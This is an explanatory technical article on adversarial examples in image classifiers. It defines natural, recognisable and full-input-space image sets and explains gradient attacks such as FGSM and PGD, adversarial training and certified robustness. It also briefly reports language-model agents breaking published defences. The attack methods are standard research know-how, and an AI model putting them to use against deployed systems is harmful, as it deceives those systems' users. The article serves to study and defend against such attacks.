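# Natural images, recognisable images and the full input space in adversarial robustness

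## Image classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers that engineers tune on labelled photographs until the answers are right. Good classifiers label nearly every new test photograph correctly. But if someone changes the pixels of a correctly labelled photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, the network may well return an absurd label. An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen to make a classifier err, and adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to withstand such inputs.

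Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report one network's accuracy on two sets of inputs. On ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the network gave the correct label 94.78% of the time. When attack programs altered each image, changing each colour value by at most 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, its accuracy fell to 0%.

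### Images as points in a cube

A digital image is a list of numbers. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers. Dividing each number by its largest possible value puts it between 0 and 1. A picture with D numbers is then a single point in [0,1]^D, a cube with D dimensions. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for networks trained on the larger ImageNet collection, D is 150,528. Moving along one axis of the cube changes one colour value of one pixel, so pictures that differ slightly in every pixel can still be close together.

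A classifier is a function f that assigns a label to every point of the cube. Usually, the network computes a score for each class, a final step called the softmax turns the scores into non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and the label is the class with the largest number. The network does the same arithmetic on every input, so it assigns a label to a grid of random static just as it does to a photograph of a cat.

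Measuring how good f is requires deciding which inputs count and how much. This is usually done with a probability distribution P over pairs (x, y), where x is an image and y its correct label. P represents the process that produces the real pictures, including how people take, collect and label them. Accuracy is the probability that f(x) = y for a pair drawn from P, and test accuracy estimates it from a sample of pictures kept out of training.

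Average accuracy is easy to estimate. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), the best CIFAR-10 model scored 98.4% on the original test set, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points. It scored 95.5% on a newly assembled test set, with an interval of 94.5% to 96.4%. Sampling error does not explain a gap that large. The new pictures probably came from a slightly different distribution, which suggests that test accuracy depends on the distribution of pictures as well as on the model.

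An average also gives almost no weight to inputs that P almost never produces. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching even one failure, so the tester almost certainly can't tell this system from one that never fails. Every test photograph can therefore have adversarial examples close to it without lowering the test accuracy.

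### The first reports

People had been deliberately fooling learned classifiers for years before anyone tried it on deep networks. By 2004, researchers had shown that spammers could get past a filter by adding innocent words to a message. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered a much stranger version of this weakness in image networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". Given an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r such that f(x + r) = l and x + r still lies in the cube. Solving this optimisation problem exactly is hard, so they approximated the solution with a standard numerical optimiser. This method produced adversarial examples for every network they studied and every sample they tried. In one figure, a network called AlexNet labels a column of altered pictures "ostrich", although they look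 like the originals, none of which it had called an ostrich.

Szegedy and colleagues also found that many of the altered images fooled other networks, including ones with a different design or trained on a separate half of the data, so the errors were not quirks of one training run. Random changes did far less harm than chosen ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the classifier was still right 51% of the time after they added random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits. Chosen changes with roughly one sixteenth of that strength brought accuracy to 0%. The researchers described the errors as low-probability pockets that random sampling around an image would rarely hit.

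A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered a simple explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A very simple classifier multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If every pixel value shifts by a tiny amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, every shift pushes the total the same way. If the weights have average size m, the total moves by ε·m·n. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than ε. Random shifts mostly cancel, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of n. For n = 150,528 and weights of similar size, the chosen shifts have nearly 400 times the effect of random ones.

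Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same method to work. In their best-known example, they changed the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store, and the network GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that convolutional networks (the standard kind for images) with random weights have adversarial examples at a distance of about the length of the input vector divided by the square root of its dimension, up to a constant factor. This is essentially the smallest distance possible, and a single well-chosen step from the input is enough to find such an example. The proof covers networks of fixed depth with smooth internal functions and layers that do not widen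 much. Because it concerns untrained networks, it does not explain the errors of trained ones, but it shows that adversarial examples can arise without bad training data.

### Measuring a small change

"A copy that looks identical" is too vague to compute with, so researchers use a distance between points in the cube instead. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three distances in common use. Let δ be the list of changes to the pixel values.

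- The ℓ0 distance is the number of entries that change at all (for colour images, researchers often count whole pixels instead).
- The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + … + δ_D²).
- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single entry.

The ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances can rank the same two changes differently. Changing one value in a CIFAR-10 image from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 under all three. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ0 distance of 3,072, an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74 and an ℓ∞ distance of only 0.031. Carlini and Wagner state that none of these measures matches human perception perfectly.

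The ε-ball of an image is the set of all inputs within distance ε of it. Under the ℓ∞ distance, this ball is a small box, because each colour value may change by at most ε independently of the others. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, adopted the customary limits, which are 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. Researchers chose such values so that the correct label should stay the same throughout the ball, but this is an assumption about how people would label the images inside, and no norm can guarantee it.

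Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which the classifier gives the correct label at every point in the ε-ball. It is therefore an average over the test images of the worst case within each ball. Because the ball includes the unaltered image, robust accuracy cannot exceed test accuracy.

### How attacks use gradients

The method that trains a network also serves to attack it. During training, a computer measures the network's error with a loss function L, which is large when the answer is wrong. It then calculates the gradient of L with respect to the network's parameters θ, which tells it how to adjust each parameter to make the loss fall. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and calculates the gradient with respect to the pixels, which tells how to adjust each pixel to make the loss rise. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step of full size:

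x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and moves the image back to the edge of the ball whenever a step takes it outside. Both methods need full access to the network. An attacker without that access can build adversarial examples on a substitute network, and these often fool the target network too.

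PGD is a local search, so it could in principle get stuck at a mild error while a much worse one lies elsewhere in the ball. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by starting PGD from 100,000 random points in the balls around several images. The searches ended at many different points, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. The evidence is limited to gradient-based attacks, and they acknowledge that isolated worse points may exist.

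### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

If an attack finds a misclassified point in the ball, the classifier is not robust at that image. An attack that finds none may have been too weak, so the share of images that survive is at or above the true robust accuracy. Computing the exact value is impractical for large networks, and Croce and colleagues note that it is NP-hard (no known method is fast in every case) even for networks with a single layer.

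Verifiers, programs that try to prove that no point in a ball changes the label, give a lower bound on robust accuracy. The share of images with such a proof is the certified accuracy, which can never exceed the accuracy that an attack measures (*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, 2026). On small networks the two can be nearly equal. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) gives results for one CIFAR-10 network on 200 test images, of which the network labelled 54% correctly without any attack. With changes of up to 1/255, the better verifier proved 50% of the images safe and 51% survived PGD, so the robust accuracy on those images is between 50% and 51%. With changes of up to 2/255, both figures were 39.5%, so the robust accuracy is exactly 39.5%. For larger networks, certified accuracy is usually well below the accuracy measured by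 attacks, and most published figures come from attacks.

An upper bound on robustness can be very misleading. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks that succeeded on 100% of images. The defence had blocked the earlier attacks but left the network's errors in place. In 2019, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote that most proposed defences were soon found to have wrong or incomplete evaluations. They called robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works, including those nobody has thought of yet.

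RobustBench tests defences with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, each run on the images still classified correctly after the earlier ones. It also excludes designs that tend to make attacks fail without removing the classifier's errors, such as classifiers with random components. Finding a defence's weak points has become partly automatic. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents attack published defences unaided. Agents using models from early 2025 broke 13% to 21% of the real-world defences.

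### Adversarial training

The most widely used defence puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ the average, for (x, y) from P, of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum represents an attacker finding the most damaging change within the ball, and the outer minimum represents the trainer choosing parameters for which even that change does little harm. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of training images, then updates the network on the altered images instead of the originals.

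Adversarial training requires a strong attack. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network partly on fast-gradient examples, its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86% to 90%. But Mądry and colleagues found that with larger ε, networks trained only against the one-step attack had no resistance to PGD. Training against PGD worked better. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step attack at 8/255, though its accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Later work has raised accuracy under attack considerably, and Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench list reaches 75.28%.

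Mądry and colleagues use a drawing to explain what robustness requires of a network. A straight line may separate two groups of dots, but if each dot grows into a square, the line cuts through some of the squares, and only a much more complicated boundary keeps them all on the correct side. Small networks could not learn such a boundary, and some of those trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class.

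### Which inputs count

Adversarial training needs a correct label for every altered image. Nobody labels these images by hand, so the computer copies each label from the original photograph. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that an image with altered pixels probably no longer corresponds to a photograph of any physical scene, and that it is hard to say what its "real" class is. They assume that a small enough change does not change the class. This is easy to accept for a change of one brightness step, but harder as the changes grow. A grid of static has no nearby photograph to copy a label from.

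Accounts also differ on why errors on unnatural inputs matter. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the networks of their day to a Potemkin village because they worked well on naturally occurring data but failed at points that are improbable under the data distribution. On that view, the errors are a sign that the network never learned the concept. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on the same problem, considers the objection that a classifier may be good enough if it works on the images one would naturally encounter. Its practical reply is that many real systems have to handle inputs from untrusted people. It also replies that a network meant to recognise birds may have learned an odd region of the input space that contains many obvious non-birds and leaves out many obvious birds.

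Both replies require more than test accuracy, but neither specifies which inputs a classifier must classify correctly. These could be the images that look like real data, all images that people can recognise, or every input in [0,1]^D. A classifier that does well on one of these sets may do badly on another.

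## Defining the natural-image set, the recognisable-image set and the full input space

The full input space X is the simplest of these sets, because it is the whole cube [0,1]^D. An ordinary image file stores only 256 levels for each pixel value, so some researchers write X as a finite grid, which for CIFAR-10 is {0, 1, …, 255}^(32×32×3). Any list of D numbers in the right range belongs to X, so nobody has to look at the image to check. The recognisable-image set R and the natural-image set N are much harder to define, because R depends on what people see in an image and N depends on how likely the image is to occur.

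### The recognisable-image set and the human oracle

An oracle is an idealised source of correct labels. For images, it usually represents human judgement. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an oracle that maps every input either to one of the task's labels or to a "garbage class", written ⊥, for inputs that nobody can label. R is then the set of inputs that the oracle maps to one of the task's labels.

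An exact definition also has to say how much agreement among people is enough. Imagine that a large crowd looks at an image x for as long as it likes, and that each person picks a label from the task's list or answers "none". Let P_H(y | x) be the share who pick label y (the notation comes from *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a method for having people rate attackers' images), and let θ be a level of agreement above one half. Then:

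o(x) = y if P_H(y | x) ≥ θ, and o(x) = ⊥ if no label reaches θ

R = {x in X : o(x) ≠ ⊥}

Because θ is above one half, two labels can never both qualify.

Real studies replace the crowd with a small panel, and their voting rules vary considerably. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, showed each image to five online workers, who could also choose "N/A", and took the majority answer. On ordinary MNIST digits, this matched the official label 99.6% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues required 70% agreement. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) set the strictest rule in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, which proposed a contest for classifiers that tell birds from bicycles. At least three people had to be certain of the answer, and each also had to be confident that none of the others would disagree. An image that most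 people can name but a few can't would pass a majority vote but fail this rule.

### The natural-image set

The definition of the natural-image set N starts from the distribution P that produces the real pictures. In *MagNet*, a defence that tries to detect inputs unlike the training data, Meng (2017) calls an example normal if the process behind the task generates it with non-negligible probability. A process that collects handwritten digits hardly ever yields a picture of a tiger, so an ordinary photograph of a tiger is not natural for that task.

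Read literally, "non-negligible" would leave N empty. So many different photographs of cats are possible that any exact grid of 3,072 numbers almost never occurs. It makes more sense to compare images with each other. Let p(x) be the probability density of P at x, and let τ be a threshold:

N_τ = {x in X : p(x) ≥ τ}

The threshold τ can be set so that N_τ contains a given share of real pictures, such as 99.9%, which leaves one in a thousand outside the set. Lowering τ makes N_τ larger, and there is no mathematically correct value.

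Tramèr and colleagues avoid the threshold by using the support of P, which is roughly the region where P assigns any probability. The support depends heavily on how one models the camera. If every pixel value carries a little Gaussian noise, every grid in X has a positive density and the support is the whole of X. Nobody knows p for real photographs. Meng approximates N by pooling existing collections such as CIFAR and MNIST, but this provides only a sample of points from N and gives little information about where N ends.

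Natural images in this sense are images that fit the source distribution, whether or not they look like good photographs. Fazlija and colleagues point out that ImageNet pictures often have low resolution, uneven lighting and other flaws that now look odd. An image with the same flaws fits ImageNet's distribution even though it isn't photorealistic. If the source is a collection of virtual-reality objects, the natural images are computer renderings.

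### What each definition counts as an error

Song and colleagues defined an unrestricted adversarial example as any image in the oracle's domain on which the classifier and the oracle disagree. In the notation above, with R as the domain, the set is

{x in R : f(x) ≠ o(x)}

This formula does not involve an original photograph. The older definition also requires an adversarial example to lie within ε of a correctly classified test image with the same true label, so every example that meets the older definition is also an unrestricted adversarial example.

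The formula leaves open how far the oracle's domain extends. Song and colleagues wrote that it should contain all images that look realistic to people, including slightly altered ones. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, kept the formula but extended the domain to any input with a recognisable class. A cartoon cat that a classifier calls a truck is an error for Dunn and colleagues. For Song and colleagues, it lies outside the domain and counts as nothing. (Both groups built such images with generative models, which are programs that produce new pictures resembling their training data.)

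Meng instead defines an input as adversarial if the classifier's output differs from people's prevailing judgement and the input does not occur naturally. The second condition excludes ordinary test errors, which Meng regards as a sign of poor generalisation and as laborious to find, since someone would have to collect and label huge numbers of natural images. But Meng's oracle can also return ⊥, which here means that the input is unlikely to come from the task's data process, and an ordinary classifier can never return ⊥. Its output therefore differs from the oracle's on every grid of static, which makes all of these grids adversarial examples. Meng accepts this. One of the two causes of misclassification Meng lists is that the classifier has to output a digit even when the image contains none.

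The table shows how four definitions treat three inputs, assuming that the data process yields photographs only.

| Definition | Test photograph with a wrong label | Line drawing with a wrong label | Random static with any label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | adversarial | outside the domain | outside the domain |
| Dunn and colleagues | adversarial | adversarial | outside the domain |
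| Meng | ordinary test error | adversarial | adversarial |
| Brown and colleagues | adversarial if all judges are certain and the classifier is confident | invalid entry | invalid entry |

Terms vary between papers, as definitions do. In *Designing Adversarially Resilient Classifiers using Resilient Feature Engineering*, Eykholt and Prakash (2018) call an input "natural" if the oracle can give it a label from the list, and "nonsense" if it can't. Their "natural domain" is therefore the recognisable set R rather than the natural set N, and it includes a cartoon cat. They define correct and incorrect answers only on this domain, so a classifier that labels static as a cat has not made a mistake.

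Other definitions compare an altered image with its original. Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, objected that most earlier definitions required only that a small change to the input alter the classifier's answer. They added the condition that the oracle's answer stay the same, and measured the size of the change by the features that matter to the oracle instead of by pixel values. For someone reading a handwritten zero, most background pixels are irrelevant. Their oracle labels every point of X and has no ⊥, which is harmless near a photograph but makes little sense for static.

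*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) separates three conditions that other papers often run together. Let x be the original, x′ the altered image and c the correct label:

- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x)
- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x)
- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′)

The three conditions agree when the classifier labels the original correctly and the change preserves the correct label. Otherwise they can differ. Suppose a network classifies a photograph of a cat as "dog", and a tiny change to the photograph switches the prediction to "cat". Because the prediction has changed, the new photograph is an adversarial example under the first condition and under the definition of Wang and colleagues, although the new prediction is correct. Even a perfect classifier has adversarial examples under the first condition, wherever a small change alters the correct label. It has none under the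 error-region condition, and *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) notes that this condition makes sense only for imperfect classifiers.

The error-region condition is the only one that works without an original image, so any definition of unrestricted adversarial examples has to use it. It is also the hardest to apply. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) describes it as typically not measurable, because altered images seldom have their own labels, and uses the corrupted-instance condition instead. Robust accuracy is also based on the corrupted-instance condition when every image in the ε-ball is given the test photograph's label.

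Fazlija and colleagues define "unrestricted adversarial example" much more narrowly. The classifier must label the original image correctly, and the alteration must not change the label people most often give the image. No pixel-space norm limits the alteration, but people must rate the altered image as hardly more "modified" than the original, within a tolerance Δ. In a study with 346 participants, all six attacks they tested failed this last requirement. These images could still count as errors for Dunn and colleagues, who only require that people can recognise them.

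A definition can also start from the attacker's goal. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) allows adversarial examples anywhere in X and sorts attackers by what the input has to achieve. An attacker who must not arouse suspicion needs an input that looks real, which roughly means an image in N. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match needs viewers to be able to follow the fight but doesn't care if the picture is cropped or has an odd border, so the set of usable inputs is closer to R. An attacker with no human audience can use any point of X.

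### Hard cases

Nearly everyone can recognise a competent line drawing of a cat, so it belongs to R. It belongs to N only if the data process collects drawings. Brown and colleagues excluded drawings, toys and sculptures from their contest but allowed photorealistic renderings. They also excluded images in which the bird or bicycle was partly hidden, cut off by the frame or smaller than half the image. A photograph of a sparrow partly hidden by a twig is recognisable but breaks their rules. The set of valid contest images is therefore much smaller than R.

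A grainy photograph taken at dusk is usually in both the natural-image set N and the recognisable-image set R. With enough added noise it leaves both, though not necessarily at the same point. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered CIFAR-10 photographs heavily while keeping the network's prediction the same. At an ℓ2 distance of about 16, roughly the size of the image content itself, the pictures looked like coloured noise, but the network still gave the original label with confidence near 1. A second, independently trained network, used as a rough stand-in for a human viewer, recognised 48.5% of them. A pilot with five people also found a gap between human and network accuracy. Random noise of the same ℓ2 size cut the stand-in's accuracy to about 15%, which suggests that distance from the original does not determine when an image leaves R.

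Borji calls the first network's answers correct because they match the source photographs, and the corrupted-instance condition supports this. But when people can no longer recognise a picture, the human oracle returns ⊥, so the network's answer is neither correct nor incorrect.

If a program produces a convincing picture of a dog that never existed, the picture is in R. Whether it is also in N depends on whether "natural" refers to where an image came from or to how probable it is. Meng leans towards origin, and treats an adversarial image as adversarial even after someone has printed it and photographed the print, because the natural process did not generate it. But membership in a set of pixel grids can't depend on origin. If a camera and a program output the same 3,072 numbers, both outputs are the same point of X, and p(x) has one value there. Under the density definition, a generated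 photograph is natural if it lies where real photographs are common.

Suppose that 1% of a camera's pictures show a screen full of television static, and that the natural-image set N is the region containing 99.9% of all its pictures. N can leave out at most 0.1% of the pictures, so it must include at least nine tenths of those showing static. These show neither a cat nor a dog, so they lie outside the recognisable-image set R for a cat-or-dog classifier. If less than 0.1% of the camera's pictures showed static, N might exclude them all, so whether N includes static depends on both the camera and the threshold.

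This contradicts the common assumption, made by Tramèr and colleagues, that the support of the data distribution is a strict subset of the inputs that the oracle can label. The assumption is reasonable for their purposes, since they are describing labelled collections, which they note are often cleaned-up selections of natural inputs. People who assemble a dataset tend to throw away the pictures they can't label, but nobody filters the output of a camera in use, which includes blurred frames, darkness and close-ups of nothing in particular. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) re-examined a labelled set of photographs made to test object recognition and found that even it contained some objects, including a tennis racket, that people have extreme difficulty recognising. N is therefore not a strict subset of R. The two sets overlap heavily, but drawings can lie in R and outside N, and some ordinary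 camera pictures lie in N and outside R.

A picture of a teapot is outside R for a cat-or-dog classifier because neither label fits, even though everyone can see what the picture shows. Eykholt and Prakash give the similar example of a person who has to label a picture of a dog as "stop sign" or "cup". A test without a "none" option hides the fact that no label fits. In one part of their experiment on human vision, Elsayed and colleagues deliberately offered people only two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane, and participants had to choose one. A cat-or-dog classifier also has to choose between two wrong labels when it is shown a teapot.

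Tramèr and colleagues made images between a 3 and an 8 by taking an 8, finding a similar 3 and copying over some of the differences. When they copied too few, people still saw an 8. Somewhere between the two digits, people disagree. Suppose that 60% of people see a 3 in an image and the rest see an 8. The image is then inside R at θ = 0.6 but outside it at θ = 0.7. If a small panel chooses the label, the result also depends on chance. The majority of five independent raters would choose "3" about 68% of the time and "8" about 32% of the time. Three raters would agree unanimously 28% of the time, but occasionally they would all choose "8", so a strict voting rule reduces this problem without removing it.

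### How R varies with the task, the observer and the viewing time

R depends on the list of labels. Adding "teapot" to the list puts a picture of a teapot in R. The digit halfway between 3 and 8 is also in R if the task is to tell digits from letters, because people who can't decide which digit it is still agree that it's a digit.

Finer labels require more knowledge from the observer. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include "Chesapeake Bay retriever", which Elsayed and colleagues thought typical participants might not be able to identify, so they merged some of the fine classes into broad ones such as "dog" before testing anyone. A clear photograph of this breed is in R for a crowd of dog breeders, but probably not for a crowd of passers-by. Recognition also depends on eyesight. Fazlija and colleagues required participants to pass a colour-vision test, since most of the attacks they studied change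 colours and a colour-blind person may well miss the changes.

Viewing time has a large effect on object recognition. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 51 kinds of object upright and in odd orientations, then asked 24 people to choose between two names for each picture. After a short exposure, a flickering pattern replaced the picture to interrupt further visual processing.

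| Viewing time | Correct, upright | Correct, unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| No limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |

Guessing alone would score 50%. If we assume that people either recognised an object or guessed, they recognised about 40% of the oddly posed objects at 40 milliseconds, 77% at 150 milliseconds and nearly all of them with no time limit. The last figure may be slightly too high because, as Ollikka and colleagues observe, someone puzzled by a picture of a stretcher can look again after seeing "stretcher" among the answers. The crowd that defines R would have to find the label in a longer list.

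With no time limit, people took two seconds on average, but harder images may need longer. *What takes the brain so long* (2020) tested small image patches that are only just recognisable, and people still recognised them significantly better with unlimited time than after two seconds. *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) measures an image's difficulty by its minimum viewing time, based on how long a flash people need to classify it. A result about what people can recognise is incomplete unless it gives the viewing time. The definition of R above sets no time limit, which makes R about as large as it can be for a given crowd and list of labels.

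### Human judgement or the facts

The definitions so far use human judgement to decide what is correct. Elsayed and colleagues reject this as a definition. They were studying whether altered images can fool people who see them only briefly, and if a mistake meant disagreeing with people, people could never make one. They argue that a mistake is a wrong answer, even if people would give the same one. Their clearest example is a program that decides whether numbers are prime, since people in a hurry are bad at this and nobody would want the program to copy their answers.

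Some classification tasks do have facts of this sort. Wang and colleagues describe a machine oracle for malicious PDF files, which opens each file in an isolated virtual computer and observes what the file does. For an unaltered photograph, the fact is what stood in front of the camera. By this standard, the hard-to-recognise tennis racket has a correct label even though most people can't supply it. People can also be wrong by this standard. Gilmer and colleagues mention camouflage and disguises, which deceive human viewers without any pixel-level manipulation. If a moth looks exactly like bark, and "moth" and "bark" are both available labels, the human oracle will say "bark" and count a classifier's correct answer of "moth" as an error.

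Many images in X have no such fact behind them. Neither the cartoon cat nor the generated photograph was made from a real cat. An altered photograph has an original, but the original's label can't always carry over, or an 8 that someone had turned into an obvious 3 would still be an 8. Elsayed and colleagues rely on small changes, and their evidence that these don't change the true class is that people with unlimited time generally still see the original class. In practice, they use unhurried viewers' answers to judge hurried viewers. They concede that showing that unhurried viewers can be fooled would require a better source of truth than human labelling.

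For altered, drawn and generated images, the only standard in general use is the judgement of people given plenty of time. This standard doesn't define a correct label for inputs outside R, so a classifier that labels static "cat" has not made an error unless the correct response is to reject the input, as in Meng's definition.

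## Why accuracy over the full input space is a poor measure

Ordinary test accuracy uses pictures from the natural-image set N. A more ambitious measure would be accuracy over the full input space X, meaning the share of all possible pixel grids that a classifier labels correctly. It would leave no input out, but it would be nearly useless, for four reasons:

1. Images outside the recognisable-image set R have no correct label to score against.
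2. Nearly every point of X is static, so a uniform average measures almost nothing else.
3. Any classifier that uses two or more labels has points where a tiny change flips its answer.
4. In every class that fills at most half of X, nearly all the images are close to such a flip.

Each claim faces objections, and the fourth probably doesn't carry over to natural images.

### Images without a correct label

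The human oracle returns ⊥ ("no label") on every image outside R, so anyone who computes accuracy over X has to decide how to score a classifier that answers "cat" on such an image.

Under Meng's definition, an ordinary classifier is wrong on every image outside R, because it can't return ⊥. If these images make up almost all of X, every ordinary classifier scores about 0%, however well it classifies photographs. A program that returns ⊥ for every input, including clear photographs of cats, then scores almost 100%.

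One could also invent labels for the rest of the cube. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) assumes a ground-truth function that gives every possible image one of the task's labels, much like Wang and colleagues' oracle. Assuming that such a function exists doesn't determine which label it gives to static.

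A more concrete rule gives each grid the label of the nearest natural image. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) build a classifier this way in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*. The rule works well close to natural images, but the labels it gives to static are arbitrary. A grid of static is far from every photograph in ℓ2 distance, and the nearest one in a collection of ordinary size is usually among the greyest and lowest in contrast, because such pictures lie closest to the centre of the cube. If the picture closest to the centre shows an aeroplane, a large part of X is labelled "aeroplane". Accuracy against these labels would mostly depend on which picture in the collection is closest to the centre.

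### How much of X is static

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so X contains 256^3072 = 2^24,576 images, or about 10^7398.

Nobody can list all the natural images, but generative models provide a rough estimate of how many there are. A model that assigns probabilities to images can also be used to compress them, storing an image with probability p in about −log₂ p bits. Researchers average this number of bits over the test images and divide by the number of values per image, here 3,072, to get the bits per dimension, b. Uncompressed images take 8 bits per value. If all natural images were about equally probable, an average of b × 3,072 bits per image would mean there are about 2^(b×3072) natural images.

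The published value of b has fallen over time. *Variational Diffusion Models* (2021) reached 2.65 on CIFAR-10, where the previous record was 2.80, and *Bayesian Flow Networks* (2023) still gave 2.64 as the best figure. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (Shen, Gan and Ling, 2025) reached 2.50 without adding altered copies to the training set. The lowest figure here is 2.37 bits per value, for a lossless code reported in *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (Li, Basri and Kluger, 2025).

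| Bits per value | Estimated natural images | Share of X |
|---|---|---|
| 2.80 | 10^2589 | 10^−4809 |
| 2.65 | 10^2451 | 10^−4947 |
| 2.50 | 10^2312 | 10^−5086 |
| 2.37 | 10^2192 | 10^−5206 |

These counts are very uncertain. An imperfect model uses more bits on average than the true distribution would, so b is probably too high, and each 0.1-bit reduction in b divides the count by about 10^92. Many models also assume continuous values, so their developers add noise to the 256 brightness levels before computing b. This gives an upper limit on the number of bits needed, which again makes the count too large.

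The assumption of equal probability has the opposite effect and can make the estimate too low. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026), many independently trained models gave the highest probabilities to visually simple CIFAR-10 test images, with smooth backgrounds and large uniform areas. Suppose that half of all pictures take 2 bits per value to encode and the other half take 3. The average of 2.5 gives an estimate of 10^2312 pictures, but the 3-bit half contains about 10^2774. A natural-image set that covers 99.9% of real pictures has to include most of those that take more bits, so it may be far larger than the estimate from the average.

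A high probability under a model doesn't guarantee that an image is natural for the task, either. As *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* notes, models trained on CIFAR-10 can assign higher probability to photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset than to CIFAR-10's own test images. The models therefore give a rough size for N but don't reliably mark its boundary.

A person could tell apart fewer than 10^2312 scenes, because much of that count must consist of near-copies with slightly different grain. Shen and colleagues point out that likelihood is sensitive to fine detail and to the exact value of each pixel. According to *Bayesian Flow Networks*, most of what people perceive in a CIFAR-10 image is in the first four of the eight bits of each value.

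Still, none of these problems is nearly large enough to make the uniform average a good measure. Natural images would make up even one millionth of X only if b were above 7.99, which would mean that photographs hardly compress at all.

R is much larger than N, since even the ε-ball of a single photograph at 8/255 holds more grids than the 10^2312 estimated for N. No formula gives the size of R, but a small calculation suggests that R is also a tiny part of X. Many recognisable pictures have large areas that differ in brightness. A very weak example is a picture whose left half is brighter on average than its right half by at least a tenth of the full range. In a random CIFAR-sized grid, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of about 0.01, so the left half is brighter by at least 0.1 with a probability of about 4 in 10^22. Thin line drawings can lack large bright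 areas, but they need other coincidences, such as hundreds of values that line up along a curve.

The average doesn't have to be uniform. One could give photographs a large weight, drawings a smaller one and static almost none. These weights are a probability distribution over images, and choosing them means deciding which images matter. The resulting measure is closer to accuracy on N or R than to accuracy over X.

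### Why no classifier is stable everywhere

One can test a classifier on static without knowing any correct labels by checking whether its answers are consistent. A classifier f is locally robust at x if it gives every point in the ε-ball of x the same label as x. This condition is defined at every point of X because it doesn't depend on the oracle, but no classifier that uses more than one label can satisfy it everywhere.

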